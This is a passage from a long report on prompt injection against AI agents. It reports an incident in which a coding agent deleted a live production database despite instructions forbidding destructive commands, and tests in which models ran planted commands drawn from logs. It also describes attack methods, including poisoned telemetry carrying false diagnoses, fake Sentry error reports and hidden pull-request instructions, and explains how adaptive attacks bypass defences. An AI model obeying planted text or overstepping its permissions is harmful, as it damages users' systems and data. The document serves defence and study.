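| RyotaK's report | Yes | Any GitHub App passed the permission check | Demonstration |
| Microsoft's report | Yes | The file-reading tool ran outside the sandbox | Laboratory test |
| CVE-2026-54316 | The attack requires it | Claude Code could visit any page on an approved site | No known exploitation as of 23 June |
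| CVE-2026-12537 | Not needed | A stranger's settings file could run code | Reported flaw |
| Forever Security | Yes, in its tests | Codex loaded guidance from the Downloads folder | Real attempt, blocked |

In nearly every case, an agent that had access to a credential or could run commands read something an outsider had written. The outsider rarely needed a maintainer's approval first. The vendors' published fixes mostly changed permissions, checks and settings. Making the model refuse more often would have helped in most of these cases but would not have fixed the flaws in the harness.

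All the planted instructions in these cases arrived as text rather than in images or recordings. But an attacker could exploit most of these harness flaws equally well with an instruction in an image. For example, if Claude had followed such an instruction, the file-reading tool that Microsoft tested would have returned the same API key.

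## Agents that operate cloud and monitoring tools

An operations agent works on software that is already running. When a service breaks, the agent looks for the cause and may also apply a fix. It relies largely on records of the service's activity, and strangers can add text to those records just by using the service.

### Diagnosing a fault

Suppose a cinema's booking site starts failing soon after an update. Monitoring software counts the errors and raises an alert when they pass a set limit. The alert starts the agent, which might then work as follows:

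1. It reads the metrics, which are measurements over time, and sees that errors began to rise at 2:10 p.m.
2. It reads the logs, which are text records of individual events, and finds that the booking service can't read dates in a new format.
3. It reads traces, which follow single requests through the parts of the system, and confirms that the failures start in the booking service.
4. It concludes that the update caused the fault and returns the booking service to its previous version.

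For another fault, the agent might restart a service or change a setting. It can also start from a ticket or run on a schedule. Engineers call this kind of automation AIOps, and they use "telemetry" to mean logs, metrics and traces. Some products only suggest a fix, while others carry it out automatically, according to Schneier on Security's *Subverting AIOps Systems Through Poisoned Input Data* (2025).

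### How a stranger's words reach the logs

A useful error record often includes what the user sent. If someone requests a page called "pickled-onions" that doesn't exist, the server logs the error along with that name. A failed login may record the username that the visitor typed. The log is accurate, but an agent that reads it later also reads text that a stranger chose.

*Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026), a paper on agents that investigate break-ins, lists other fields of this kind in cloud logs, such as the names of stored files and the text a browser sends to identify itself. An agent that views a dashboard as a screenshot could read the same text there. One request to a public website may be enough to reach an agent that reads these logs, whereas an attacker needs at least an account to reach a pipeline agent on GitHub.

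### A false diagnosis with a harmful cure

*When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, 2025) presents an automated attack on operations agents. The attacker can use the target's public website but knows nothing about the agent or the system behind it. A program called AIOpsDoom explores the site to find where it accepts input, then sends faulty requests containing the attacker's text. The resulting errors carry the text into the telemetry, and enough of them set off the alert that starts the agent.

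The injected text offers a false explanation for the errors and a matching fix, such as reverting a program to a version with a known security hole. The agent's task is to find a cause and a fix, so the text seems to provide both without telling the agent to abandon that task.

In the USENIX Security 2026 version of the paper, Pasquini and colleagues report tests on three applications (a social network, an online shop and a hotel booking system). They combined these with two agent designs, two OpenAI models and three harmful fixes, and ran each of the 36 combinations five times. The attack succeeded in about 90 per cent of the 180 runs.

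| What varied | Success rates |
| --- | --- |
| Application | Social network 97%, shop 92%, hotel booking 82% |
| Model | GPT-4o 96%, GPT-4.1 84% |
| Agent design | ReAct 91%, Flash 89% |
| Harmful fix | Install an old version 93%, add the attacker's software source 88%, weaken a security setting 88% |

The hotel system was the hardest target because the only text it recorded from outsiders was the web address they requested, and address formatting garbled the message. The paper lists 13 failures in 60 runs on this system, which would make the success rate 78 per cent, not 82.

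A run counted as a success if another language model judged that the agent's proposed fix matched the attacker's. The researchers checked 20 of these verdicts by hand and found no mistakes. Such a fix takes effect only if the agent can act alone or an engineer approves it. Requiring approval may help less than it seems to, because the agents often added correct details of their own, such as the exact version of the web server. An engineer who checked those details would find them accurate and might trust the rest.

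Pasquini and colleagues also tried ten standard prompt injections on the combination that was easiest to attack. None worked, and in 54 per cent of runs the agent recognised the text as malicious. A company that tested its operations agent only with familiar injections could therefore wrongly conclude that the agent was safe.

### Removing strangers' words from telemetry

AIOpsShield, the researchers' proposed defence, replaces text that outsiders can supply with labels, instead of trying to recognise malicious text. To find the fields that outsiders can fill, the defender runs AIOpsDoom against the application before the agent goes into use, with a harmless marker in place of the attacker's text. The defender then creates templates that locate the fields where the marker appears in logs, metrics or traces. When the agent later requests telemetry, AIOpsShield replaces the contents of those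 fields, so that a username becomes "User#12". The same name always gets the same label, so the agent can see that one user caused forty errors without reading what that user typed.

None of the attacks succeeded with AIOpsShield in place, but it can still fail if the defender misses a field or the telemetry has no regular structure to match. It also doesn't cover text that reaches the agent by another route, such as a malicious tool.

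The defence appeared to interfere little with the agent's ordinary work. On 12 fault-finding tasks, each run three times, an agent succeeded in 17 of 36 runs with the defence and 18 without it. But these tasks involved only two kinds of fault, a wrong network port and a missing database user, and neither depends on what visitors type. If a surname with an apostrophe crashed the cinema's booking form, the agent might need to see the surname to find the cause.

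### Tests on more models

For *LogJack*, Shah (2026) tested eight models in April 2026 on logs, error reports and build output stored in Amazon's cloud. He planted commands, mostly presented as routine repair instructions, in 32 of these records and ran each record five times per model. He also included ten records with no planted command. The agent could read the records and issue commands, but the test harness intercepted them before they could do harm. In the main test, the agent had permission to fix problems as well as investigate them.

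| Model | Issued the planted command | Issued any dangerous command | Issued a dangerous command on harmless records |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 2% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0% |
| Devstral 2 | 15.6% | 57.5% | 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 18% |
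| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 19.4% | 0% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 never issued a planted command, but the planted text still seems to have influenced it. It issued other dangerous commands in about a fifth of the attack runs and in none of the harmless ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes did part of what the attacker wanted. In one case, it identified a command as suspicious and removed the part that would have sent data out, but used the rest to change a production setting.

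Claude Opus 4.6 issued dangerous commands about as often on harmless records as on planted ones. Some of the harmless records described past incidents and the steps engineers had already taken, and an agent that repeats old repairs can cause damage without an attacker. Shah identified dangerous commands by matching text patterns that he had not validated, so the last two columns are less reliable than the first.

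All 160 attempts against Sonnet failed. Shah's upper limit of 2.3 per cent for the success rate understates the uncertainty because it treats the runs as independent, and five runs on the same record tend to end the same way. If each of the 32 records is counted once, the Wilson formula gives an upper limit of 3.84 ÷ 35.84, or about 11 per cent. The only OpenAI model in the test was GPT-4o, from 2024, so the results are weak evidence about that company's newer models.

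When Shah told the agents to report their findings without carrying out any fixes, Llama still issued the planted command in 30 per cent of runs, while no other model exceeded 2 per cent. A model may not follow that instruction, but an agent without a tool for changing the system can't make the change even if the planted text misleads it.

An agent that only writes reports can still mislead the people who read them. In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) used gpt-4o-mini, without tools, as an assistant for security analysts. In each test, they added text to 120 simulated records of attacks. Text that imitated the record's formatting made the model omit the attack, play it down or call the activity harmless in 96 per cent of its summaries. Text presented as coming from the security team made it label 68 per cent of the attacks as harmless. Plain demands to ignore earlier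 instructions never changed a label, and standard injections also failed in the AIOpsDoom tests.

### Agentjacking through error reports

In June 2026 the company Tenet Security described an attack it called agentjacking, in which the instruction arrived in an error report. Many developers use a service called Sentry to collect error reports from their applications. Websites that use Sentry commonly include a public key in the code they send to visitors, so that visitors' browsers can report errors. The key doesn't let anyone read existing reports, but an attacker can copy it and use it to submit a fake report.

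In a demonstration by Tenet, which sells security for AI agents, a developer asked a coding agent to do routine debugging. The agent read the fake report and ran the attacker's command on the developer's machine. Tenet says the planted text is indistinguishable from Sentry's own repair advice, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*.

This attacker has an easier task than the one in the AIOpsDoom tests, who must cause a real error and hope that the application records the right field. Sentry accepts the whole report from outside the application. The key identifies the report's project but doesn't prove that the application sent it.

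### Azure DevOps and borrowed permissions

Azure DevOps is a Microsoft service that combines code hosting, pipelines and work tickets, and a Microsoft connector lets agents use it through the Model Context Protocol. In July 2026 researchers at Manifold Security showed that hidden instructions in a pull request could mislead an agent using this connector. Underhill (2026) explains in *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* that the agent could then access sensitive information with the permissions of the developer who had asked it for a review.

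Those permissions may extend well beyond the project under review, so someone who can submit a change to one project could use a reviewer's agent to reach another that only the reviewer can open. The planted instructions could also approve the pull request and start pipelines, according to Rankiteo's *Azure DevOps MCP Flaw Lets Hidden PR Comments Hijack AI Agents*, so an attacker could change software as well as read data.

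Britain's environment department, Defra, describes the same weakness in its guidance on the connector, *Azure DevOps Model Context Protocol (MCP) Server*. It warns that an attacker could hide an instruction in a bug report or work item, and that the connector runs with the user's full permissions. Administrators can limit which parts of Azure DevOps the connector reaches, for example by allowing work items but not code. That would reduce the damage, but an agent that needs both would still have access to both.

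### The planted prompt in Amazon Q

In July 2025 Amazon released a version of its Q Developer extension, a coding assistant for the editor Visual Studio Code, that contained a destructive prompt. The prompt instructed the assistant to delete files on the user's computer, along with cloud storage, servers and user accounts (AWSInsider, *Formatting Flaw Foils Attempted Prompt Injection on Amazon Q*, 2025). *Hacker Exposes Amazon Q Security Flaws Using Covert Code* (Johnivan, 2025) reports that an intruder added the prompt to the project's repository on 13 July and wanted to warn users about security flaws.

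In its *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), Amazon Web Services traces the intrusion to a GitHub token with too much access in its build service's configuration. It says the intruder used the token to commit malicious code, which the release process then automatically included in version 1.84.0. The code reached users but couldn't run because of a syntax error, and Amazon says the code changed no customer's systems. The company replaced the credentials, withdrew the version and released 1.85.0.

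The intruder's mistake therefore prevented the damage. The model never received the prompt, so the incident doesn't show whether it would have obeyed. Without the mistake, the code would have called Amazon's command-line agent when a developer started the extension, according to Vulners' *CVE-2025-8217 Inert Malicious script injected into Amazon Q Developer Visual Studio Code*. Code running on a developer's computer could have deleted files without an agent, but the agent was useful to the intruder because it could look for each user's cloud resources and work out how to delete them.

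### An accident without an attacker

PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, lost its database in late April 2026 through an accident, not a prompt injection. One of its coding agents, running on Claude Opus 4.6 in Cursor, was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the service for testing, when it ran into a credential problem. The agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at the hosting company Railway, according to AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026). The volume held the live database. The deletion took nine seconds and led to a 30-hour crisis for the company and its customers.

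Chandler (2026) reports in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* that the agent had instructions not to run destructive commands unless explicitly asked. But PocketOS's chief executive, Jeremy Crane, put more of the blame on the systems around the model. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, Railway allowed a single call to delete a volume without confirmation, and the backups were on the same volume. The agent also had a token that worked outside the staging environment.

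Much of this account comes from Crane, who had a stake in how people divided the blame. But the permissions he describes would have been just as useful to an attacker, who could have planted an instruction that misled the agent into making the same call with the same token.

### Why operations leave less time to catch a mistake

An operations agent changes services that people are already using. If it is misled, engineers can reverse many of its changes but can't always undo the consequences. A misled code-review agent usually produces a comment or an approval, and someone may notice the problem before the software reaches users.

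| Action | Possible harm | What engineers can undo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Restart a service | Repeated interruptions | They can stop the restarts, but users may have lost work |
| Return to an old version | A known security hole reopens | They can reinstall the new version, but an intruder may already have got in |
| Change permissions | An outsider gains access | They can remove the access, but not recall copied data |
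| Delete data | Records disappear | They can restore the data only if a separate backup survives |

Urgency also makes checking harder. A maintainer who is unsure about a pull request can leave it for later, but during an outage, checking a fix can prolong the downtime, so the engineer on call has a reason to approve the first plausible one. An attacker can create that pressure deliberately, because the same faulty requests that put the false diagnosis in the logs can also trigger the alert.

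## How well training and filtering protect the model

An agent that investigates faults or reviews code has to read text written by strangers, so its developers try to stop the model from obeying instructions in that text. They can mark the text as untrusted, train the model to give it less authority, or have a second model scan it first. These defences stop many simple attacks, but attackers who tailor their text to a particular defence usually get past it. Most of the defences were designed for text and are even less effective against attacks that use images.

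### Marking untrusted text

In spotlighting, a technique from Microsoft, the harness marks everything that comes from outside. The simplest version puts a tag before and after a web page and tells the model not to follow instructions between the tags. A stronger version marks the text throughout, for instance by replacing every space with an unusual character. A kettle review might then reach the model as "boils^quickly^but^the^lid^sticks". Any instruction planted in the review would carry the same marks.

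Prompt sandwiching, a related technique, repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, so that the model reads the real task last.

David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, accepts in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that marking untrusted text can make attacks harder. But the model still reads the marked text and may not follow the rule about how to treat it. Neither technique helps much when the planted text appears to serve the user's request, as the false diagnoses in the AIOpsDoom tests did.

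### Training the model to rank instructions

An instruction hierarchy ranks the developer's standing instructions above the user's, and the user's above anything a tool returns. The model's maker trains it on examples in which these conflict and rewards it for following the higher-ranking one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on safety tests of the company's flagship model, says the model resisted 99.99 per cent of users' attempts to override higher-ranking instructions.

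Instructions that arrive through tools are harder for models to resist than direct injection. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that the previous generation of OpenAI's models seldom failed against direct injection, but failed more often against attacks through tools and outside content. One likely reason is that such attacks need not openly contradict the user. An agent that has to repair a build must take some guidance from the error messages, and a planted message can look like a real one.

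The ranking also depends on the harness labelling each source correctly. In GitInject, the harness loaded a stranger's instruction file as the project's own guidance, which gave the stranger's text a high rank.

StruQ, short for "structured queries", puts the instruction and the data in separate slots, divided by reserved tokens, and deletes those tokens from the data so that an attacker can't fake the boundary. It then trains the model on examples in which the data slot contains planted instructions and the correct response ignores them. This is close to the two slots that Willison hoped for in 2022. However, the model has only learned from examples to respect the separation, which a database would enforce in its code.

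SecAlign trains the model on pairs of responses to the same input. Suppose a user asks for a summary of a hotel review that contains a planted request for a poem. Response A summarises the review, and response B is a poem. If p is the probability that the model gives a particular response, training increases this difference compared with the original model:

log p(A) − log p(B)

If the poem was originally four times as likely as the summary, training might make the summary 10,000 times as likely as the poem. But the probability of the poem never reaches zero, and the training pairs cover only some of the ways to word a planted request. Meta has released Meta SecAlign, an open model trained this way.

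OpenAI and Anthropic use simulated attacks in training. OpenAI trains its models against GPT-Red, an automated attacker, while trying to preserve their ability to do legitimate tasks. Anthropic exposed Claude to injections in simulated web content and rewarded it for recognising and refusing them, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*.

### Classifiers and hidden tests

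A classifier is a second model, usually much smaller, that labels incoming text as safe or an attack. If it flags a web page, the harness can withhold the page from the agent. A company can add a classifier without retraining the main model, but the classifier often has to judge text without knowing what the user wanted. For example, a manager or a stranger could write "Close this ticket when you are done."

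Making a classifier stricter also produces more false alarms. In the census of GitHub described earlier, about one item in 3.3 million was an attack. A classifier that wrongly flagged only 1 per cent of harmless items would raise about 33,000 false alarms for each real attack. A list of forbidden phrases produces fewer false alarms, but David C warns against relying on one because attackers can always reword their attacks.

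Data Sentinel and MELON detect a planted instruction by its effects rather than its wording. Data Sentinel gives a detector model a secret word to repeat and tells it to ignore the incoming text. If the model doesn't repeat the word, the text has presumably diverted it. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless summarising task in place of the user's request. Any tool calls the agent makes in both runs probably came from the text it read, not from the user.

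### Attacks that adapt to the defence

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve defences, ten against prompt injection and two against jailbreaks. The twelve included all of the defences above except the general hierarchy training. The researchers, who came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, used adaptive attacks, which are adjusted to each defence instead of taken from a list.

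In most of the attacks, a language model proposed attack texts, a program tried them on the defended model and scored the results, and the scores guided the next proposals. One version retrained the proposing model on its scores, while another kept the best texts and had a model rewrite them. The table shows the results for the prompt injection defences.

| Defence | Method | Success rate of the adaptive attack |
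| --- | --- | --- |
| Spotlighting | Marks text | Over 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | Over 95% |
| StruQ | Separate slots and training | 100% |
| Meta SecAlign | Training on pairs of responses | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Classifiers | Over 90% each |
| PIGuard | Classifier | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Secret word | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Second run | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |

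On a fixed set of attacks, spotlighting and sandwiching held the success rate to as little as 1 per cent, and Meta SecAlign's reported rate was 2 per cent. The success rates of adaptive attacks can't be used to rank the defences because the tests differed. Against StruQ, for example, the attacker only had to make the model print a chosen phrase, while against Meta SecAlign the attacker had to make an agent misuse its tools.

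People did even better than the automated search. More than 500 took part in an online contest and together broke every scenario in a selected set, while the search broke 69 per cent of them.

The tests favoured the attacker, who had a large computing budget and, when facing a classifier, saw its confidence score after each attempt. A stranger who opens a pull request normally gets much less feedback. But attackers can download several of these defences, including Meta SecAlign, and practise on their own copy. Nasr and colleagues still consider classifiers useful against unsophisticated attackers. This matters because the attacks in the GitHub census were simple enough that removing hidden text stopped all of them.

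Training may still protect models, despite the failure of StruQ and Meta SecAlign. In older research on image classifiers, training against a fixed set of attacks also failed. Training gave real protection only when it generated new, optimised attacks throughout, and only against the kinds of attack it included. OpenAI's training with GPT-Red is closer to this approach, so its protection is more likely to last.

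### Why fixed tests flatter a defence

A fixed test measures the average success of known attacks, but an attacker needs only one that works. If a defence blocks 99 of 100 listed attacks, its measured failure rate is 1 per cent, yet an attacker who finds the remaining one can use it every time. Developers may also have designed the defence using the same list or similar attacks.

A model can also do better on a test because nobody wrote the attacks for it. After the public competition reported in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, the organisers reran 2,679 successful attacks on the original 13 models and two others. The attacks succeeded 45 per cent of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16 per cent against the newer Gemini 3 Pro. Some of this apparent improvement may come from the choice of attacks, because people had developed some of them against Gemini 2.5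 Pro, while nobody in the competition had attacked Gemini 3 Pro.

OpenAI's own tests show that results can vary widely with the attacks used. On its automated tests of indirect injection, resistance rose from 96.23 per cent, presumably for GPT-5.6 Sol, to 99.79 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. In another test, an agent doing a browsing task could reach a simulated message board that contained instructions to disclose private information or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions 52 per cent of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI had repeatedly revised this test to provoke such behaviour, so the 52 per cent figure doesn't estimate how often the model fails in ordinary use. Even so, that result would have been hard to predict from a score of 96 per cent on the automated tests.

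### What images change

A text classifier receives no characters from an image, so it misses instructions in pictures. Running text-recognition software on every image and scanning the output should catch plain writing, but it may miss faint letters that the model can read and the software can't. It would also miss attacks that use NVIDIA's picture puzzles or a computed perturbation.

The scanner also has to check the exact version of the image that the model receives. In an image-scaling attack, the words appear only after the software shrinks the picture, so a scanner that checks only the uploaded file misses them. For a model like LLaVA-NeXT, the scanner has to check every tile as well as the shrunken copy of the whole picture.

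Marking works less well on images too. The harness can label a whole image as untrusted, but it can't put marks between words in the image that it hasn't found. StruQ's filter deletes reserved tokens, but an image reaches the model as vectors and contains none. A developer could replace each image with a written description and defend that as text. The agent would lose any details the description left out, and an instruction planted in the image could mislead the model that writes the description.

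Other defences alter the image to try to destroy a perturbation. Resizing, compression and SmoothVLM stopped most of the CrossMPI images in the 2026 tests described earlier. But Yang and colleagues had not optimised those images against SmoothVLM or compression, so the results have the same weakness as those from a fixed test set.

Adaptive attacks may well succeed against defences of this kind. Nasr and colleagues point out that automated attacks on text are slow and unreliable, and that skilled people often beat them. With images, gradient methods that need little compute have broken published defences far more effectively than any person could, and have fooled a classifier and its attack detector at the same time. These methods usually need the model's weights, so closed models have some protection as long as perturbations developed on other models transfer to them poorly.

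### The public competition by setting

The competition's overall success rates ranged from 0.5 to 8.5 per cent per attempt, depending on the model. These rates combine results from three kinds of agent, and only the computer-use agents worked from screenshots.

| Setting | Scenarios | Success per attempt, all models | Images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tool use | 18 | 4.82% | No |
| Computer use | 8 | 3.13% | Screenshots |
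| Coding | 15 | 2.51% | No |

In the computer-use scenarios, the planted text appeared in places such as adverts and sidebars. These results therefore cover instructions that an agent reads on a screen, but not perturbations or text that appears when an image shrinks.

Failure rates varied widely between models. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in 16.2 per cent of computer-use attempts, nearly double its rate for tool use. Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model overall, also failed more often in computer use than in tool use, at 1.1 per cent compared with 0.6. Every other model failed most often in tool use. The organisers suggest that the failure rate for coding was low because the test conversations came from real coding sessions and resembled the models' safety training.

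The competition counted only attacks that stayed hidden from the user, so its rates understate how often the agents did harm. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16 per cent of attempts, roughly twice its reported rate. The most resistant models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, did so in 1 to 3 per cent. These higher figures are more relevant for a pipeline agent that runs unattended, because an attacker can use a stolen credential whether or not the agent mentions the theft.

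The attackers knew more than most real ones would, because they saw the conversation up to the point of attack and knew the exact action they had to trigger. But they had only one turn, so they couldn't build up an attack over several messages. Most of the models ran without extended reasoning, which may have made them more vulnerable. In the rerun, Kimi K2 failed 30 per cent of the time with reasoning and 35 per cent without.

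The results support the view that training matters. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar scores on a difficult science test, but attacks succeeded 8.5 per cent of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8 per cent against Kimi K2. Across all the models, the correlation between science score and attack success was weak (−0.31) and not statistically significant. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* attributes more of the difference to the model family and how its maker trained it.

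### The effect of repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, all n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each independent attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. An attacker would need 69 attempts for an even chance of success, or 693 if training cut the rate to 0.1 per cent. This tenfold increase is a serious obstacle if each attempt requires a new pull request, but a small one if each is a web request that ends up in a log.

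Real attempts are seldom independent because some tasks are easier to attack than others, so the formula overestimates the risk. Suppose attacks succeed 2 per cent of the time on half the tasks and never on the other half. The average success rate is still 1 per cent, but an attacker who tries each task 100 times can expect to succeed at least once on only about 43 per cent of all tasks. In GitInject, an extreme case, every attack on GitHub worked in either all five runs or none, so repeating an attack unchanged gained nothing.

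Published results for Claude Opus 4.5 fit this pattern. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives its failure rates on a set of strong attacks from Gray Swan, the security company that ran the public competition:

| Attempts | Measured | Expected if independent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

Attackers who learn from their failures push the rate the other way, as the automated attacker in *BrowseSafe++* did by revising its instructions.

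An attack that works on one target may also be more likely to work on others. In the public competition, one template with minor changes worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. The attacks that broke Claude Opus 4.5 worked on other models 44 to 81 per cent of the time. If thousands of projects use the same model and harness, one good attack could work on many of them, so their low individual risks don't average out as independent risks would.

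### Results for current models

Anthropic has published separate results for coding, browsers and computer use, and a team that read only the coding result would badly underestimate the risk in computer use. VentureBeat reports that in February 2026 an attacker failed in all 200 attempts on Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment. When the same model controlled a graphical interface with extended reasoning turned on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time. By the 200th attempt, the attacker had succeeded in 78.6 per cent of cases without additional safeguards and 57.1 per cent with them.

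In browser tests, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5 against an adaptive attacker that had 100 attempts per environment. Of the attacks the model encountered, 8.0 per cent succeeded against the model alone and 1.4 per cent succeeded with improved safeguards. The corresponding rates for Claude Sonnet 4.5 were 13.8 per cent and 1.9 per cent, so the safeguards made a larger difference than the choice of model.

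Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, did better still. Attacks on its browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. If each scenario counts as one trial, the Wilson formula gives an upper limit of about 2.9 per cent for the attack success rate. Anthropic also reports that in its agent safety tests, the largest gains over Claude Opus 4.8 were in resistance to prompt injection across coding, computer use and browser use.

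Anthropic and OpenAI report results on a benchmark from Gray Swan. Schneier (2026) quotes Anthropic's figures in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, and they are shown here with OpenAI's.

| Model | Source of the figures | Success within 15 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | Anthropic | 16.5% |
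| GPT-5.6 Sol | Anthropic | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 8.5% |

The two companies give different rates for GPT-5.6 Sol, so their tests must have differed, and the table can't show how GPT-6 Astra compares with Claude Opus 5. Comparisons within one company's figures are safer. In OpenAI's figures, the rate drops by about two-thirds from one model to the next.

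The failure rate on OpenAI's automated tests fell much more, from 3.77 to 0.21 per cent, a factor of 18. The two measures aren't the same, but the gap suggests that some of the improvement is specific to GPT-Red's attacks, which OpenAI used for both training and testing. Even at 0.21 per cent, 100 independent attempts would have about a 19 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

OpenAI's version of the Gray Swan benchmark is a fixed set of 1,810 attacks from competitions held in early 2026, and nobody adapted them to GPT-6 Astra. After the earlier public competition, the organisers gave each participating company the attacks on its own models and on open models to help it improve. Later models may therefore have trained on attacks similar to those in the benchmark. This use of the data is sensible, but it makes a low score weaker evidence that a model will resist new attacks.

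The benchmark includes computer use, but OpenAI reports a single figure for computer use, coding and tool use combined. A separate OpenAI test uses images, but it pairs them with requests that the model should refuse from any user, so it measures something closer to jailbreaking. These figures can't show how well GPT-6 Astra would resist an instruction hidden in a picture.

Claude Opus 5.5, from September 2026, roughly matched or outperformed Claude Opus 5 on every prompt injection test in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). But it refused malicious requests from users less often than any other model evaluated, so a model that resists injected instructions isn't necessarily cautious about its user's requests. Anthropic has since released newer models, announced in November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

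### Can developers remove the flaw?

David C argues that there is a good chance developers will never fix prompt injection the way they fixed SQL injection, because marking, training and detection are all attempts to add a distinction between instructions and data that language models lack. He advises organisations to distrust any product that is claimed to stop prompt injection and to prefer suppliers who explain how they reduce it.

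He also fears that prompt injection will repeat the history of SQL injection. Developers built SQL databases into many websites before they took injection seriously. Attacks peaked around 2010, and better defaults came only after years of break-ins. Companies are now adding language models to their products in much the same way.

The developers' best reply is that attacks on their newer models succeed far less often. The drop in each company's own figures is too large to dismiss, and it appears in coding, browser and computer-use tests. But OpenAI admitted in December that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder.

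The disagreement is mostly about what counts as good enough. David C's argument rules out the kind of guarantee that a parameterised query gives, but it sets no lower limit on the failure rate. A model could become so hard to mislead that most attackers would give up, even without a strict boundary between instructions and data. The published rates don't show that any model has reached that point, because they come largely from fixed collections of attacks or from the developers' own attackers. Stronger evidence would come from independent researchers attacking a current model with both images and text, as persistently as Nasr and colleagues attacked the twelve defences.

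Even a very low success rate leaves a risk when an attacker can try many targets. At Claude Opus 5's rate of 0.2 per cent for a single attempt, one attack on one project would probably fail, but someone who planted an instruction in 1,000 such projects could expect about two successes. One might be enough if the agent held the credentials for a widely used package. David C advises that if a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for a language model.

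## Limiting what a misled agent can do

Even a well-trained agent will follow some planted instructions, so its operators also have to decide what it can reach when it does. Security engineers follow a rule called least privilege, which gives each program only the permissions its job requires. OpenAI similarly advises businesses that access controls must keep working when an agent is mistaken or misaligned. This protection doesn't depend on anyone spotting the injection, because an agent that can't reach a publishing token can't leak it, whether the instruction was in a comment or a picture.

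### GitInject's test of countermeasures

Isbarov and colleagues tested five countermeasures and two combinations on the pipeline agents in GitInject. They used nine of their attacks, leaving out the two that arrive through issues, and five ordinary review tasks, such as finding a vulnerability or noticing out-of-date documentation. They ran every task and attack five times under each configuration, but the table counts tasks and attacks, not runs.

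| Configuration | Ordinary tasks completed, of 5 | Attacks that still worked, of 9 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No countermeasure | 5 | 9 |
| Checkout step doesn't store the token | 5 | 6 |
| Restricted tools | 4 | 5 |
| Markdown files removed | 4 | 3 |
| Only trusted authors can start the agent | 4 | 0 |
| Agent can only advise | 4 | 9 |
| Token not stored, restricted tools and Markdown removed | 4 | 2 |
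| The same three plus the author filter | 3 | 0 |

All nine attacks worked without a countermeasure, so each must have been tested on a model it could mislead. The results therefore show how much each countermeasure helps once the model has been misled.

One line in the workflow file stops the checkout step from leaving the GITHUB_TOKEN on the runner. Adding it stopped three thefts and didn't cause any ordinary tasks to fail, but it didn't protect Google's API key, which the attack takes from another running program. Isbarov and colleagues recommend the change for every repository that uses the checkout step, whether or not it runs an agent.

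Restricting the agents' tools removed the shell commands they had used to find credentials, which stopped every theft in the test. It also made one ordinary task fail, because that task needed a shell. A short list of permitted commands can still be unsafe. Google's workflow already limited its agent to five commands for printing and searching text, and those were enough to find a token. Isbarov and colleagues also warn that blocking the commands they tested doesn't block every way to reach a credential.

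Neither measure stopped the four attacks on the review's verdict, which require no shell and no secret.

Removing Markdown files from the runner stopped all six attacks that used an instruction file. The attack that wastes money still worked, as did the one theft and the one false verdict that arrived through a pull request's description. The agent also loses the project's real documentation, which is presumably why it failed an ordinary task. Harnesses load instructions from other file types too, so a project would have to update its filter whenever a vendor adds one. The filter also wouldn't remove a picture that the agent opens as part of the proposed change. Anthropic's fix, which loads only guidance that maintainers have already merged, is less disruptive.

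The author filter stopped all nine attacks because they all came from people who were not on the trusted list. It would not stop an instruction file that a maintainer had already merged, or an attacker who had taken over a trusted contributor's account. It also excludes every outsider's changes from automated review. That might matter little to a company with a private repository, but a project that receives 60 per cent of its changes from outsiders would lose automated review of those changes, which may be the ones the maintainers most wanted help with.

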